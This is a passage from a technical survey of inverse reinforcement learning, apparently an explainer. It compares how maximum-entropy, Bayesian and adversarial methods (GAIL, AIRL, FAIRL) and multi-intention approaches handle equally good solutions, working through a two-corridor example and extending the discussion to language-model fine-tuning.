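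maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E.

The standard way to solve such a constrained problem is to replace the constraint with a weighted penalty, which gives H(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_E). The multipliers θ act as reward weights, because for fixed θ the best policy is the softly optimal one for the reward θ · φ. The algorithm alternates between computing that policy and adjusting θ, raising the weight of any feature the policy collects too little of.

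With the left-corridor feature, θ is the b of the earlier sections. It starts at 0, where the policy goes left with probability 0.50, which is 0.4 below the expert's rate. With a step size of 1, the first update raises θ to 0.4, and the policy then goes left with probability 0.60. The next update raises θ to 0.70, and it keeps rising towards 2.20, where the policy goes left with probability 0.90. Without the feature, the demonstrations don't constrain the choice of corridor, so the policy takes each corridor half the time. The method thus splits evenly between equally good solutions that the features don't distinguish, but if a feature records the expert's habit, the method learns a reward for that habit.

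Randomness does not solve the obstacle problem. If the car can steer to −1, 0 or +1 and its average position must be 0, the most random policy chooses each course a third of the time, so it hits the obstacle at 0 in one run out of three.

An older version of the method maximises the entropy of whole runs, which includes randomness in the environment. Gleave and Toyer warn that this favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Suppose the left corridor has a revolving door that lets the walker out on either side at random, with no effect on the reward. The older version would go left two times in three, while the causal version would still split evenly between left and right.

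### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards. It starts with a prior probability for each reward, set before the learner sees any demonstrations, and multiplies it by the probability of the expert's choices under that reward. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced the method in 2007, calculated the probability of the choices by assuming that the expert is Boltzmann-rational.

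Suppose b is either 0 or 2, with equal prior probability, and β = 1. If b is 0, each choice has a probability of 0.5, so the ten recorded runs have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If b is 2, the runs have a probability of 0.88⁹ × 0.12, or about 0.038. This is 39 times as high, so the probability that b is 2 rises from 50% to 97.5%.

That confidence depends on leaving habit out of the model. Suppose instead that, when b is 0, the expert may go left with any fixed probability from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand. If b is 0, the ten runs then have a probability of 1/110, or about 0.009, and the probability that b is 2 falls to 81% because habit could also explain the same demonstrations.

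A learner that has to act on such a distribution can maximise the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this minimises its expected loss. The average b is 1.95 in the first calculation and 1.61 in the second, so in both cases the learner always goes left, even if that takes an extra step. Its policy therefore doesn't show the difference in confidence between the two distributions. The amount of computation required is another obstacle. According to Gleave and Toyer, by 2022 researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

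### Adversarial methods

The more features a learner has to match, the fewer ties remain. Ho and Ermon considered the extreme case, in which the reward can assign a separate number to every state-action pair. The learner then has to match the expert's occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency of each pair. They proved that if nothing restricts the reward, training a softly optimal policy on the inferred reward reproduces this measure exactly. Each occupancy measure corresponds to only one policy, so at a tie the learner must copy the expert and go left nine times in ten.

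Exact matching fails with limited data because a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs in a large task, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon's practical algorithm, GAIL, compares the expert's and learner's distributions less strictly. A discriminator D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner, and the policy earns more reward for pairs with higher estimates. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner's pairs from the expert's.

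Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that GAIL and a later method, AIRL, differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the two distributions, and added a third method, FAIRL. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, still classify the three this way. In the table, ρ_E and ρ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, and h = log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(ρ_E/ρ) for an ideal discriminator.

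| Method | Reward for the policy | What the policy minimises |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log D | Jensen–Shannon divergence, minus an entropy bonus |
| AIRL | h | Reverse KL divergence: log(ρ/ρ_E), averaged over the learner's behaviour |
| FAIRL | −h · exp(h) | Forward KL divergence: log(ρ_E/ρ), averaged over the expert's behaviour |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a compromise: it averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. All three measures are zero when the learner matches the expert and positive otherwise. For an expert who goes left nine times in ten, they give the following values:

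| Learner's policy | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-to-one split | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0.11 | 0.04 | infinite |
| Coin toss | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Always right | 2.30 | 0.53 | infinite |

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that every divergence has the same solution if the learner can match the expert exactly. The learner can do so in the corridor example, so all three methods settle on the nine-to-one split if we ignore GAIL's entropy bonus, which would pull its policy slightly towards an even split. None of them leaves the learner free to prefer the right corridor as an equally good route.

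The methods settle on different solutions when the learner cannot represent the expert's behaviour. A mode is a cluster of similar behaviour, such as passing an obstacle on the left. Forward KL is mode-covering because it becomes infinite if the learner never does something the expert does. Reverse KL is mode-seeking because it becomes infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does, but increases only by a limited amount if the learner leaves out one of the expert's modes.

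*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses the obstacle to show why this matters. Suppose the expert passes on each side half the time, and the learner must choose between two policies. The first always passes on the left. The second passes on the left in 40% of runs, passes on the right in 40% and crashes in 20%. Forward KL is infinite for the first policy and 0.22 for the second, so minimising it selects the policy that crashes. Minimising Jensen–Shannon divergence does too, since it is 0.22 for the first policy and 0.07 for the second. Reverse KL is 0.69 for the first and infinite for the second, so minimising it selects the safe policy. If the second policy crashed in 80% of runs, its Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise to 0.42, and minimising that measure would also select the safe policy. This fits Ke and colleagues' description of Jensen–Shannon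 divergence as capable of either behaviour.

Ke and colleagues also calculated the best policy exactly in two small tasks, a choice among three actions and a grid of nine squares. In both, reverse KL selected one of the expert's routes, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon blended them. Their larger tests with simulated robots provide little evidence about ties, because the demonstrations came from trained programs that each had only one way of moving. They also had to mix in some of the true reward to make the training converge reliably, although IRL is supposed to work without access to that reward.

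Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether mode-seeking explains why adversarial methods do much better than behaviour cloning. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. Cloning and FAIRL both use forward KL, so the direction of the KL cannot explain the gap. They attributed it to FAIRL and AIRL also matching the states the expert visits. They did not settle whether mode-seeking helps, because testing that would require an expert with several modes.

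When a task has several good solutions, it is natural to think that learning one is enough, and Ke and colleagues argue for this explicitly. InfoGAIL, by contrast, learns a policy for each mode. A mode-seeking method can only choose among the solutions that the expert showed, because reverse KL gives an infinite penalty to any route missing from the demonstrations, whether or not it reaches the goal.

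### Why AIRL can penalise a good route

AIRL's designers wanted a reward that they could use again elsewhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built the learned reward f into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

When training succeeds, π equals the expert's policy π_E and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The two terms in the denominator are then equal, so f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s). This is the soft-optimality reward with v = 0. In the corridor example, it gives −0.11 for turning left, −2.30 for turning right and 0 for every later step.

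Suppose there is a third corridor, also three steps long, that the expert never used. Its ideal reward is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. A neural network might instead give entering it a probability of one in a thousand, for a reward of −6.9. If another expert wandered into a thirty-step detour in one run out of ten, the detour would get −2.30, so the learner would prefer it to the unused short corridor. The reward contains no separate step cost or goal reward to correct this.

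This reasoning is sound if the expert is softly optimal, because such an expert takes every action at least occasionally and its rarer actions are worse. The penalty is a mistake only when the expert avoided the route for some other reason, such as not knowing about it.

Fu and colleagues recognised that this form of reward depends too closely on the original environment. In several of their experiments, it only encouraged the learner to mimic the expert and failed to produce useful behaviour after the environment changed. They therefore split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a term that absorbs shifts between present and future reward. This recovers the true reward only under certain conditions.

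### The fitted policy and the retrained policy

AIRL and maximum causal entropy IRL both learn a reward and train a policy alongside it, but an agent later trained on the reward can behave differently from that policy. With b = 2.20 and λ = 1, the fitted policy goes left nine times in ten. If an engineer discards this policy and trains a new agent only to maximise the reward, the new agent always goes left, because left is worth 9.20 and right is worth 7.

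If the learned b is 0, both routes are worth 7 and the new agent may settle on any split. The split will depend on details such as the random starting values of the agent's network or the order in which the program lists the actions. Any split is harmless in the original building, but the engineer should not expect the nine-to-one split again.

Retraining with an entropy bonus reproduces the split only if the temperature λ is the same as when the reward was learned. At λ = 0.5, the new agent goes left in 98.8% of runs, and at λ = 2 in 75%. Ho and Ermon also assume in their theorem about exact matching that the final training includes the entropy bonus. Sun and van der Schaar describe IRL as learning a reward whose maximisation will "induce the behavior policy". Without the entropy bonus, no value of b induces the nine-to-one expert's policy.

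GAIL's only useful product is the fitted policy. *f-IRL* (2020) lists GAIL and FAIRL among methods that match the expert without recovering a reward, because the ideal discriminator outputs one half everywhere once training converges. With GAIL's reward, log D, every action would then earn about −0.69. A new agent trained on this reward would try to end each run as soon as possible, whether or not it reached the goal.

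Gammelli and colleagues say a recovered reward is used for retraining, which is needed for a new building. A good score for the fitted policy therefore doesn't show that the reward is good.

Recent papers differ in how they combine learning the reward with learning the policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) learns both together from a language model's demonstrations, as a two-level problem in which the policy must fit the data and also be optimal for some reward. *SR-Reward* (2025) learns the reward separately from the policy, although it trains both at the same time. It notes that no theory guarantees that adversarial training performs better than inferring a reward first and then learning a policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains each component once, in sequence, instead of alternating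 between them.

The most informative numbers come from *IR³* (2026), which infers the reward behind a trained language model's behaviour and then trains another model on it. The new model reproduced the results of the original, the expert, much more closely than its behaviour. Under the true reward, the expert scored 4.55 on average and the starting model 2.15. The model trained on the recovered reward scored 4.41, which closes 94% of the gap, and it won 48.1% of comparisons against the expert, where 50% would be parity. But its KL divergence from the expert fell only by about half, from 0.046 to 0.024.

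However, *IR³* compares the new model with the expert, not with a policy trained alongside the reward. A direct test would freeze a learned reward, train new agents on it with and without the original entropy bonus, and count how often each agent takes each of several equally good routes. Such evidence is still scarce, so the case for a difference rests mainly on the mathematics.

### The families compared

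The last column gives the outcome for the nine-to-one record. In the Bayesian row, b is either 0 or 2, as in the calculation above.

| Family | What it matches | What it does at a tie | Two-corridor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | The expert's usual action, by the widest margin | Creates the largest preference its bounds allow | Always left |
| Feature matching | The expert's average features | Accepts any policy with the same averages | Nine to one if "left" is a feature, otherwise any split |
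| Syed and Schapire's game | At least the expert's amount of each desirable feature | Accepts any policy that falls behind on none | At least nine in ten left if "left" is desirable, any split if neither corridor is |
| Maximum causal entropy | Average features, with the most randomness | Splits evenly | Nine to one and b = 2.20 if "left" is a feature, otherwise a coin toss |
| Bayesian IRL | The expert's choices, weighed against a prior | Keeps several rewards in play | Always left if it maximises the average reward |
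| GAIL | Occupancy, by Jensen–Shannon divergence | Copies the expert's proportions where it can | About nine to one, with no reusable reward |
| AIRL | Occupancy, by reverse KL | Copies the proportions, or drops a mode if it must | Nine to one, but always left after plain retraining |
| FAIRL | Occupancy, by forward KL | Copies the proportions, or blends modes if it must | Nine to one, with no reusable reward |

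## What happens when the demonstrations themselves contain several solutions?

So far, the demonstrations have come from one expert with one habit. Real demonstrations often come from many people who do the same task in different ways. Suppose two people use the building with the two corridors. One always goes left, the other always goes right, and each makes five runs. The learner receives all ten runs without knowing who made which.

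### One reward or two?

People may act differently because they have different goals or because they reach the same goal by different paths, as *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. In the building, both walkers may have b = 0 and differ only in habit. Or the left-walker may have b = 2 and the right-walker b = −2, so that each would walk an extra step to keep to their usual side.

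A learner that fits one reward to all ten runs infers b = 0 in both cases, because a five–five split implies a tie under both exact and soft optimality. That is correct if the walkers share a reward. If they don't, a robot that runs errands for them and tosses a coin at the entrance earns an average of 8 under the left-walker's reward, where always going left would earn 9. Under the right-walker's reward, it earns an average of 6 where 7 was available.

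Fitting a separate reward to each walker is appropriate when the two people have real preferences, but if they differ only in harmless habits, the method infers preferences that neither person has.

Measuring how varied the demonstrations are does not help to choose between these options. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration* sorts states and actions into ten groups each, then computes the share of actions in each state group that belong to the most common action group. This share was low for a robot hand rotating an object and for a simulated walker, which indicates varied behaviour, but it would be equally low whether the demonstrations pursued two goals or took two paths to one goal.

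Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, add another possible cause, which is that people with the same goal can differ in how consistently they pursue it. For example, two shoppers may be heading for the same electronics shop, but one keeps wandering into side corridors. A learner that ignores this difference may wrongly infer that the one who wanders has a different goal.

### Why a single-peaked policy averages solutions or drops them

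Robot policies often draw continuous actions, such as a steering position, from a bell curve, which has only one peak. In the earlier example, the driver passes an obstacle at +1 in half the demonstrations and at −1 in the other half. The bell curve that makes these demonstrations most likely is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, a policy that samples from this curve steers into it 38% of the time, although the driver never did.

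The corridor choice avoids this problem because a table of probabilities can assign half to left and half to right, and no action lies between them for averaging to produce.

When demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, a mode-seeking method learns to pass on only one. This is safe until something blocks that side and leaves the learner with no alternative. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) object to single-peaked policies for this reason in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*.

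Dropping a solution can also distort the reward AIRL learns, because its discriminator compares the exponential of the reward with the learner's probability of taking the action. Suppose the expert takes a route half the time, so that its ideal reward is log 0.5, or −0.69, but the learner takes it only once in 10,000 runs. With a reward of −4.6, the discriminator already assigns a 99% probability that a run on this route came from the expert. Raising the reward to its ideal value would increase that only to 99.98%, so training barely changes the reward. The route's reward therefore stays far too low, even though the route appears in half the demonstrations.

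### Gleave and Habryka's two flags

Gleave and Habryka (2018) gave an early warning about adversarial methods in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To learn several related rewards at once, they began with a version of maximum causal entropy IRL that pulls each task's reward weights towards the average over all tasks.

The test used a 9×9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One reward favoured silver, another gold, and a third both. The learner saw 1,000 demonstrations for each of two rewards and between 1 and 100 for the remaining one. Two demonstrations of the remaining task were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five repeats, while ordinary single-task IRL needed at least 50 even in its best repeat. Learning a single reward from all the demonstrations pooled together did well on the task that favoured both metals, but never earned a positive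 total on either of the other two.

Gleave and Habryka ran into problems when they moved to AIRL, which can handle larger tasks. They modified a standard problem, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, by adding a second hill so that there was a flag on each side. Reaching the goal flag earned 100 points, touching the other flag, a decoy, lost 100, and using the engine carried a small penalty. AIRL found near-optimal solutions when the goal flag was always on the same side, but when the side changed at random from run to run, it could not reliably find a good solution even after 100 demonstrations. The multi-task version built on AIRL also failed.

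Gleave and Habryka concluded that adversarial IRL performs well only where the optimal policy has a single mode. They conjectured that this limitation is related to mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, where a network that should produce varied images produces only a few kinds.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ties than this conclusion suggests. The state included the positions of both flags, so only one direction was right in any given run. A policy with a single peak in each state could have solved the task perfectly. AIRL failed to learn when to go left and when to go right, which is a different problem from choosing between two equally good hills. Gleave and Habryka also did not test the mode-collapse explanation directly.

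They also reported that new policies trained on the learned reward failed from most random starting points, even when the policy learned alongside that reward did well.

Sharing information between tasks has since worked in harder settings. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) combines a few demonstrations of a new task with many of related ones. The method succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average across navigation and manipulation tasks, 24.7 percentage points more than the strongest alternative on each task. The variety came from objects, table layouts and starting positions, so these results also leave open what happens when several solutions are equally good.

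### A reward that keeps every solution

Freymuth and colleagues tackled equally good solutions directly. Their method, Versatile IRL, uses a mixture policy, which combines several bell curves so that each can settle on a different solution. It builds the reward in stages:

1. Start with a rough guess q₀ at how likely the expert is to produce each possible run.
2. Train a discriminator φ to estimate log(p/q), where p is the expert's distribution and q is the current guess.
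3. Multiply the guess by exp(φ), which raises it for runs that it underrated.
4. Fit the mixture policy to the new guess, use samples from it to train the next discriminator, and repeat.

The final reward is the sum of all the corrections:

R(x) = log q₀(x) + φ₀(x) + φ₁(x) + …

For the two walkers' ten runs, a first guess of nine to one in favour of left gives left a reward 2.20 higher than right. If the first discriminator corrects only half of the error, it adds 1.10 to right relative to left, and the guess becomes three to one. A second correction of 1.10 makes the guess even, and the two corridors end up with equal rewards.

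The sum matters because it can represent more solutions than the policy used to find it. Freymuth and colleagues tested this with a walker that takes five steps, each either up or down, which gives 32 equally good paths. They learned the reward from 8,000 demonstrations using a policy that mixed only ten bell curves, then trained a new policy with 25 bell curves on the finished reward. The new policy found paths that the original had never explored. When they trained a new policy on the reward from their comparison method, which combined AIRL's form of reward with the same kind of mixture policy, it mostly found paths that method had already explored. When they evaluated the rewards directly, the AIRL-style reward could not distinguish the unexplored good paths from random ones.

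"Unexplored" here means unexplored by the learner. The demonstrations covered all 32 paths, with about 250 examples of each, so the experiment doesn't show that Versatile IRL can find a good path that no expert used. Its target reward is the logarithm of how often the expert produces a run, so, like AIRL's, it penalises unused routes and rewards habits. Versatile IRL keeps every solution in the demonstrations but ranks them by how often the expert used them.

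### A shared task and a personal style

A second design allows for personal preferences but tries to keep them out of the task's reward. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward behind strategy i as

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ · Sᵢ,

where R₀ is a task reward that everyone shares, Sᵢ is the extra reward for that strategy, and αᵢ sets its weight. Each strategy has its own AIRL discriminator, and all of them train the shared part. A penalty on the size of Sᵢ pushes whatever the strategies have in common into R₀.

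For the two walkers, the goal reward and the step cost would go into the shared part, and the preferences for left and right into the personal ones. A robot for a third person could then use R₀ alone and take whichever corridor is shorter.

This relies on the demonstrators having different habits. If both walkers went left, the penalty would be smallest with the whole preference for left in the shared reward R₀ and none in the personal parts. When nine people out of ten go left, most of the preference still ends up in R₀. The method therefore can't distinguish a habit that everyone has, such as driving on the left in Britain, from part of the task.

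Chen and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum balanced on a cart, with 20 strategies, and on a one-legged robot that moved forward by either hopping or crawling. The learned task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the robot, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for AIRL. The pendulum's personal rewards had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for AIRL trained on each strategy separately. This difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.043).

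The simulated tests favoured the method because Chen and colleagues trained the demonstrators on a task reward plus a bonus for being different, which is the structure the formula assumes. In a less artificial test, people guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes (push, slice and topspin). The robot learned all three, striking 83% of balls overall and returning 90% with topspin, its best stroke. The learned task reward was also higher for successful returns (1.48) than for copies of them that the researchers had edited to look like misses (1.28).

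In all these tests, the method received a label for the strategy used in each demonstration. The ten runs in the building have no such labels.

### Sorting runs by intention

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, infer the labels and the rewards together. They assume that K different rewards lie behind the demonstrations and use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with missing labels. It starts with K random rewards and alternates between two steps:

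- Expectation: for each run i and reward j, compute the probability zᵢⱼ that the run came from that reward. This is proportional to ρⱼ, the current estimate of how common reward j is, times the probability of all the run's actions under reward j.
- Maximisation: set ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over all runs, then refit each reward by maximum likelihood, counting run i with weight zᵢⱼ.

The algorithm was tested on 12 paths from two experts in a 5×5 grid with puddles. One expert walked around the puddles and the other ignored them. With K set to 5, the algorithm found two distinct policies, which matched the two experts, and three copies of them. After the first round, it gave one path a 0.3 probability of coming from the expert who avoided puddles. That uncertainty was appropriate, because either expert could have taken the path.

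In a driving simulator, a person imitated four kinds of driver, from one who avoided every collision to one who hit every car. The learner then had to serve a driver who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. Sorting the earlier drives by intention worked better than pooling them all or learning from the current drive alone.

The two walkers show why this kind of sorting fails when each run contains only one choice. Suppose it starts with two rewards, one under which a person goes left 60% of the time and one under which it is 40%. The first step assigns each left run to the first reward with probability 0.6 and each right run with probability 0.4. Left runs then make up 60% of the first reward's weight, so nothing changes in later rounds. Starting from 90% and 10% would be just as stable, because each pair gives every run an overall probability of one half, as does a single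 reward with b = 0. Even a million such runs could not distinguish two intentions from one indifferent expert.

Longer records change this. Suppose each record covers one person's ten walks through the building in a day, and half the records are all left and half all right. With the same starting rewards, an all-left day is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely under the first reward as under the second. After one round, the first reward's b rises from 0.41 to 4.05, and after another to 40.5. The algorithm has separated the two people perfectly, but it would have inferred the same enormous preferences if neither person had a preference (b = 0) and each walked by fixed habit.

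Babeş-Vroman and colleagues noticed a similar effect with one expert and one path. The path crossed no puddles, but it was one of many equally short routes. Their method inferred that the expert disliked puddles, because that preference made the observed path more likely than the routes not taken.

### Intentions that change during a run

People and animals also change their minds partway through a demonstration. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) applies expectation-maximisation to individual steps. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of past steps, estimates the probability of each intention at every step. The algorithm multiplies each estimate by the probability of the observed action under that intention's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the network estimates a 0.7 probability that a thirsty mouse is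 seeking water and 0.3 that it is going home. If the mouse's next move has a probability of 0.1 under "water" and 0.8 under "home", the probability of "home" rises to 0.77.

The first test used a grid where a simulated expert became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. The model tracked this hidden frustration and predicted held-out behaviour better than four alternatives. Its average error in recovering the value of giving up was 5.60, against 6.74 for a single-reward method, but the single-reward method had a lower error on the original goal, at 2.06 against 2.40.

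The model separated seeking water, returning home and exploring in recordings of ten mice in a 127-node maze. It predicted held-out moves better than an earlier switching model, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. It also identified phases in videos of people remotely operating a robot arm, which Sheng and colleagues named approach, grasp, carry and idle.

These phases are easy to recognise, but they need not be separate intentions. Someone who wants to put a cup on a shelf has to approach the cup, grasp it and carry it, and a single reward for the cup being on the shelf explains all three. The switches between phases may arise because the model's states omit something, such as whether the gripper already holds the cup.

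A tie can also produce false switches between intentions. If a walker with b = 0 alternates between the corridors out of boredom, a network with memory can learn the pattern. The model would then fit the record with two intentions, one for left and one for right, that swap after every walk.

Predictive accuracy also doesn't determine how many intentions there are. On the robot data, the held-out log-likelihood kept improving, from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six. Sheng and colleagues reported results for four because with five or more the segments became too short to name. That choice is sensible for describing behaviour, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as an intention.

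### A second optimum or a second intention?

The clearest evidence on this question comes from a simulated arm reaching for one of six targets. The arm can reach most points with its elbow bent either way, and the true reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to the target. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, grouped 600 demonstrations by how similar the movements were, without telling the algorithm how many groups to expect. The algorithm found twelve groups, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down for each target.

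Mone and colleagues then learned a reward for each group. Each learned reward penalised the other elbow position, although the true reward is the same for both. On a distance scale from 0 (a perfect match with the true reward) to 1 (the maximum distance), the separate rewards averaged 0.71 with AIRL. When they combined the two rewards for each target by taking the higher score at each point, the distance fell to 0.54.

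They compared this with Ess-InfoGAIL, one of a family of methods that learn a single policy with an extra input for choosing between behaviours. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), an early member of the family trains the policy so that its behaviour reveals which input it received. Ess-InfoGAIL reached 0.62 when given the correct number of targets, six. The finer sorting therefore gave worse rewards than the coarser method until someone recombined the groups.

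Mone and colleagues see the split as an advantage because it lets a user choose which way the elbow bends. That is fair if the purpose is control, but for learning what the task requires, the twelve rewards include six unnecessary distinctions.

Taking the higher score also helps only when the groups are two ways of doing the same thing. In the driving simulator, it would combine a reward for avoiding collisions with one for causing them, so the car could do either. Even for two harmless habits, the result depends on numbers that the demonstrations don't determine. With b = 2 for the left-walker and b = −2 for the right-walker, the higher values are 9 for left and 7 for right, so the corridors no longer tie. Giving the right-walker 2 extra points for the right corridor instead would explain the same choices, but both corridors would then score 9.

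A different way of comparing movements can give the opposite grouping. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) used a kitchen task in which people picked up an object from different sides. Its method put both valid grasps in one group and the failed attempts in another, while the alternative methods separated the two valid grasps from each other, much as they separated the failures. GiB's grouping was right for that task, but it would have been wrong if one side had been too hot to touch and only some of the people had known.

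Some methods assume that experts who behave differently are different types. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) infer the limits that different experts respect, such as the distances that cars and trucks keep from other vehicles. They tell types apart by how often an expert visits each state and takes each action there, and they assume that no two types share a policy. The two walkers would therefore count as different types because they use different corridors, even if they want the same thing.

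In the strongest theoretical result, Zhu and colleagues prove that sufficiently long records determine the rewards, the levels of randomness, the share of each combination of reward and level, and the number of rewards and levels. The proof assumes that the environment is known, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the rewards follow a convention that removes harmless differences in scale and timing. Records of 2KH|S| − 1 steps are long enough, where K is the number of rewards, H the number of levels of randomness and |S| the number of states. With two rewards, two levels and 80 states, that is 639 steps. In simulations with 300 records of 1,000 steps, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters gave the right K and H in 90 to 100% of repeats.

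But the theorem assumes that every demonstrator is softly optimal, so if someone always goes left, the model has to attribute this to a preference, even if it is a habit. The theorem therefore proves uniqueness only among explanations that exclude habit.

The same difficulty affects Zhu and colleagues' study of 79 white storks over 140 autumn migrations. The chosen model had four rewards and three levels of randomness. Younger birds tended to belong to a class that flew southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. This fits the hypothesis that older, dominant birds can secure food locally, but some of the difference could come from routes that birds learned early and kept. The randomness may also have a purpose. The more erratic birds tended to be further ahead on the route, and the researchers link this to earlier findings that leading storks search for rising air and others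 follow them.

Three accounts of the two walkers show why more data from the same building would not resolve this:

| Why one goes left and the other right | Original building | Left corridor one step longer |
|---|---|---|
| Both are indifferent and have different habits | one left, one right | both right |
| Each would walk two extra steps to keep to one side | one left, one right | one left, one right |
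| Each knows of only one corridor | one left, one right | one left, one right |

Indifference, preference and ignorance would all produce the same records in the original building, however long the learner watches. Making the left corridor longer would let the learner distinguish indifference from the other two, but not preference from ignorance.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that observing two softly optimal experts with the same reward is enough to recover it, up to a constant, if their environments differ in a suitable way. But the learner can't assume that the two walkers have the same reward, because that is what it has to determine.

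## Is any acceptable solution enough, and can one be learned from demonstrations alone?

If a robot only has to reach the goal, one good route is enough, and its user may not care whether the two walkers have different preferences or just different habits. Joshi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that one good answer is also enough for most question answering, so they ask the learner to match the demonstrator's value rather than the distribution of answers.

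Their main application is supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns from questions paired with expert answers. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each word the expert wrote, given the words before it. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares this objective with the main one researchers use to evaluate the finished model, which is whether it answers new questions correctly. The two objectives differ when a question has several right answers. Evaluation accepts a valid proof that differs from the expert's, but training penalises any probability the model gives to that proof because it leaves less for the expert's version. *RASFT* (2026) similarly criticises standard fine-tuning for treating the expert's solution as the target when it is only one of the possible solutions.

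### What the learner has to assume

Joshi and colleagues describe the problem as a contextual bandit, which is a decision problem with a single step. The learner sees a question x, gives an answer y and earns a reward r(x, y) between 0 and 1. The value V(π) of a policy is its average reward over questions from some fixed source. If every answer is simply right (1) or wrong (0), the value is the policy's accuracy. The learner gets m questions with one demonstrated answer each, and never sees a reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a policy π̂ that satisfies

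V(π̂) ≥ V(demonstrator) − ε.

Without further assumptions, a learner can't infer anything about new questions from the demonstrated answers. It can assume either a demonstrator class, which is a known list of policies that includes the demonstrator's, or a reward class, which is a known list of reward functions that includes the true one. In mathematics, a demonstrator class would have to describe how particular students write out their solutions, while a reward class only has to describe what makes a solution correct.

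If the demonstrator always gives an optimal answer, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small demonstrator class. The proof converts each policy in the demonstrator class into a reward that is 1 for every answer the policy sometimes gives and 0 for every other answer. The resulting reward class is no larger than the demonstrator class. A learner that scores well under the reward built from the demonstrator's policy mostly gives answers the demonstrator might have given, all of which are optimal under the true reward. Any method that works for small reward classes therefore works for small demonstrator classes too.

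The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because a single reward can have very many optimal demonstrators. With ten questions that have three right answers each, a demonstrator could choose evenly among any non-empty subset of the right answers to each question. There are seven such subsets per question, so there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible demonstrators. If the demonstrator can use any proportions, there are infinitely many. The corridor task with b = 0 is a smaller example.

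Matching the demonstrator's distribution can be impossible when matching the value is trivial. Suppose every question has two correct answers, and the demonstrator chose one for each question by tossing a coin and always gives that answer. If there are twice as many questions as demonstrations, at least half the questions never appear in the data. The learner can only guess which answer the demonstrator prefers on those questions, but its value is perfect either way because both answers are correct.

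### How maximum likelihood can go wrong

Maximum likelihood picks the policy in a given class that makes the observed answers most probable. To use it with a reward class, a learner first has to turn the rewards into a class of policies. The natural choice is the class of every policy that is optimal under at least one of the rewards.

Joshi and colleagues show the danger with two rewards. The reward r₀ accepts only the answer 0 to every question, while r₀₁ accepts both 0 and 1. The true reward is r₀, so every demonstrated answer is 0. These answers also fit r₀₁, since it accepts 0 too.

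A policy that answers 0 to every question in the data and 1 to every other question is optimal under r₀₁, so it belongs to the class. It also gives the data a probability of 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood. With 100 demonstrations and 10,000 equally common questions, this policy is right on at most 1% of the questions. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any number of demonstrations, the policy is still wrong on most questions if the set of questions is large enough.

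This learner has adopted a reward that permits answers the expert would reject. But the theorem only shows that maximum likelihood may choose such a policy. Always answering 0 has the same likelihood, and a neural network trained only on zeros would almost certainly answer 0 to new questions too. The good result would then come from how the network generalises, not from maximising likelihood.

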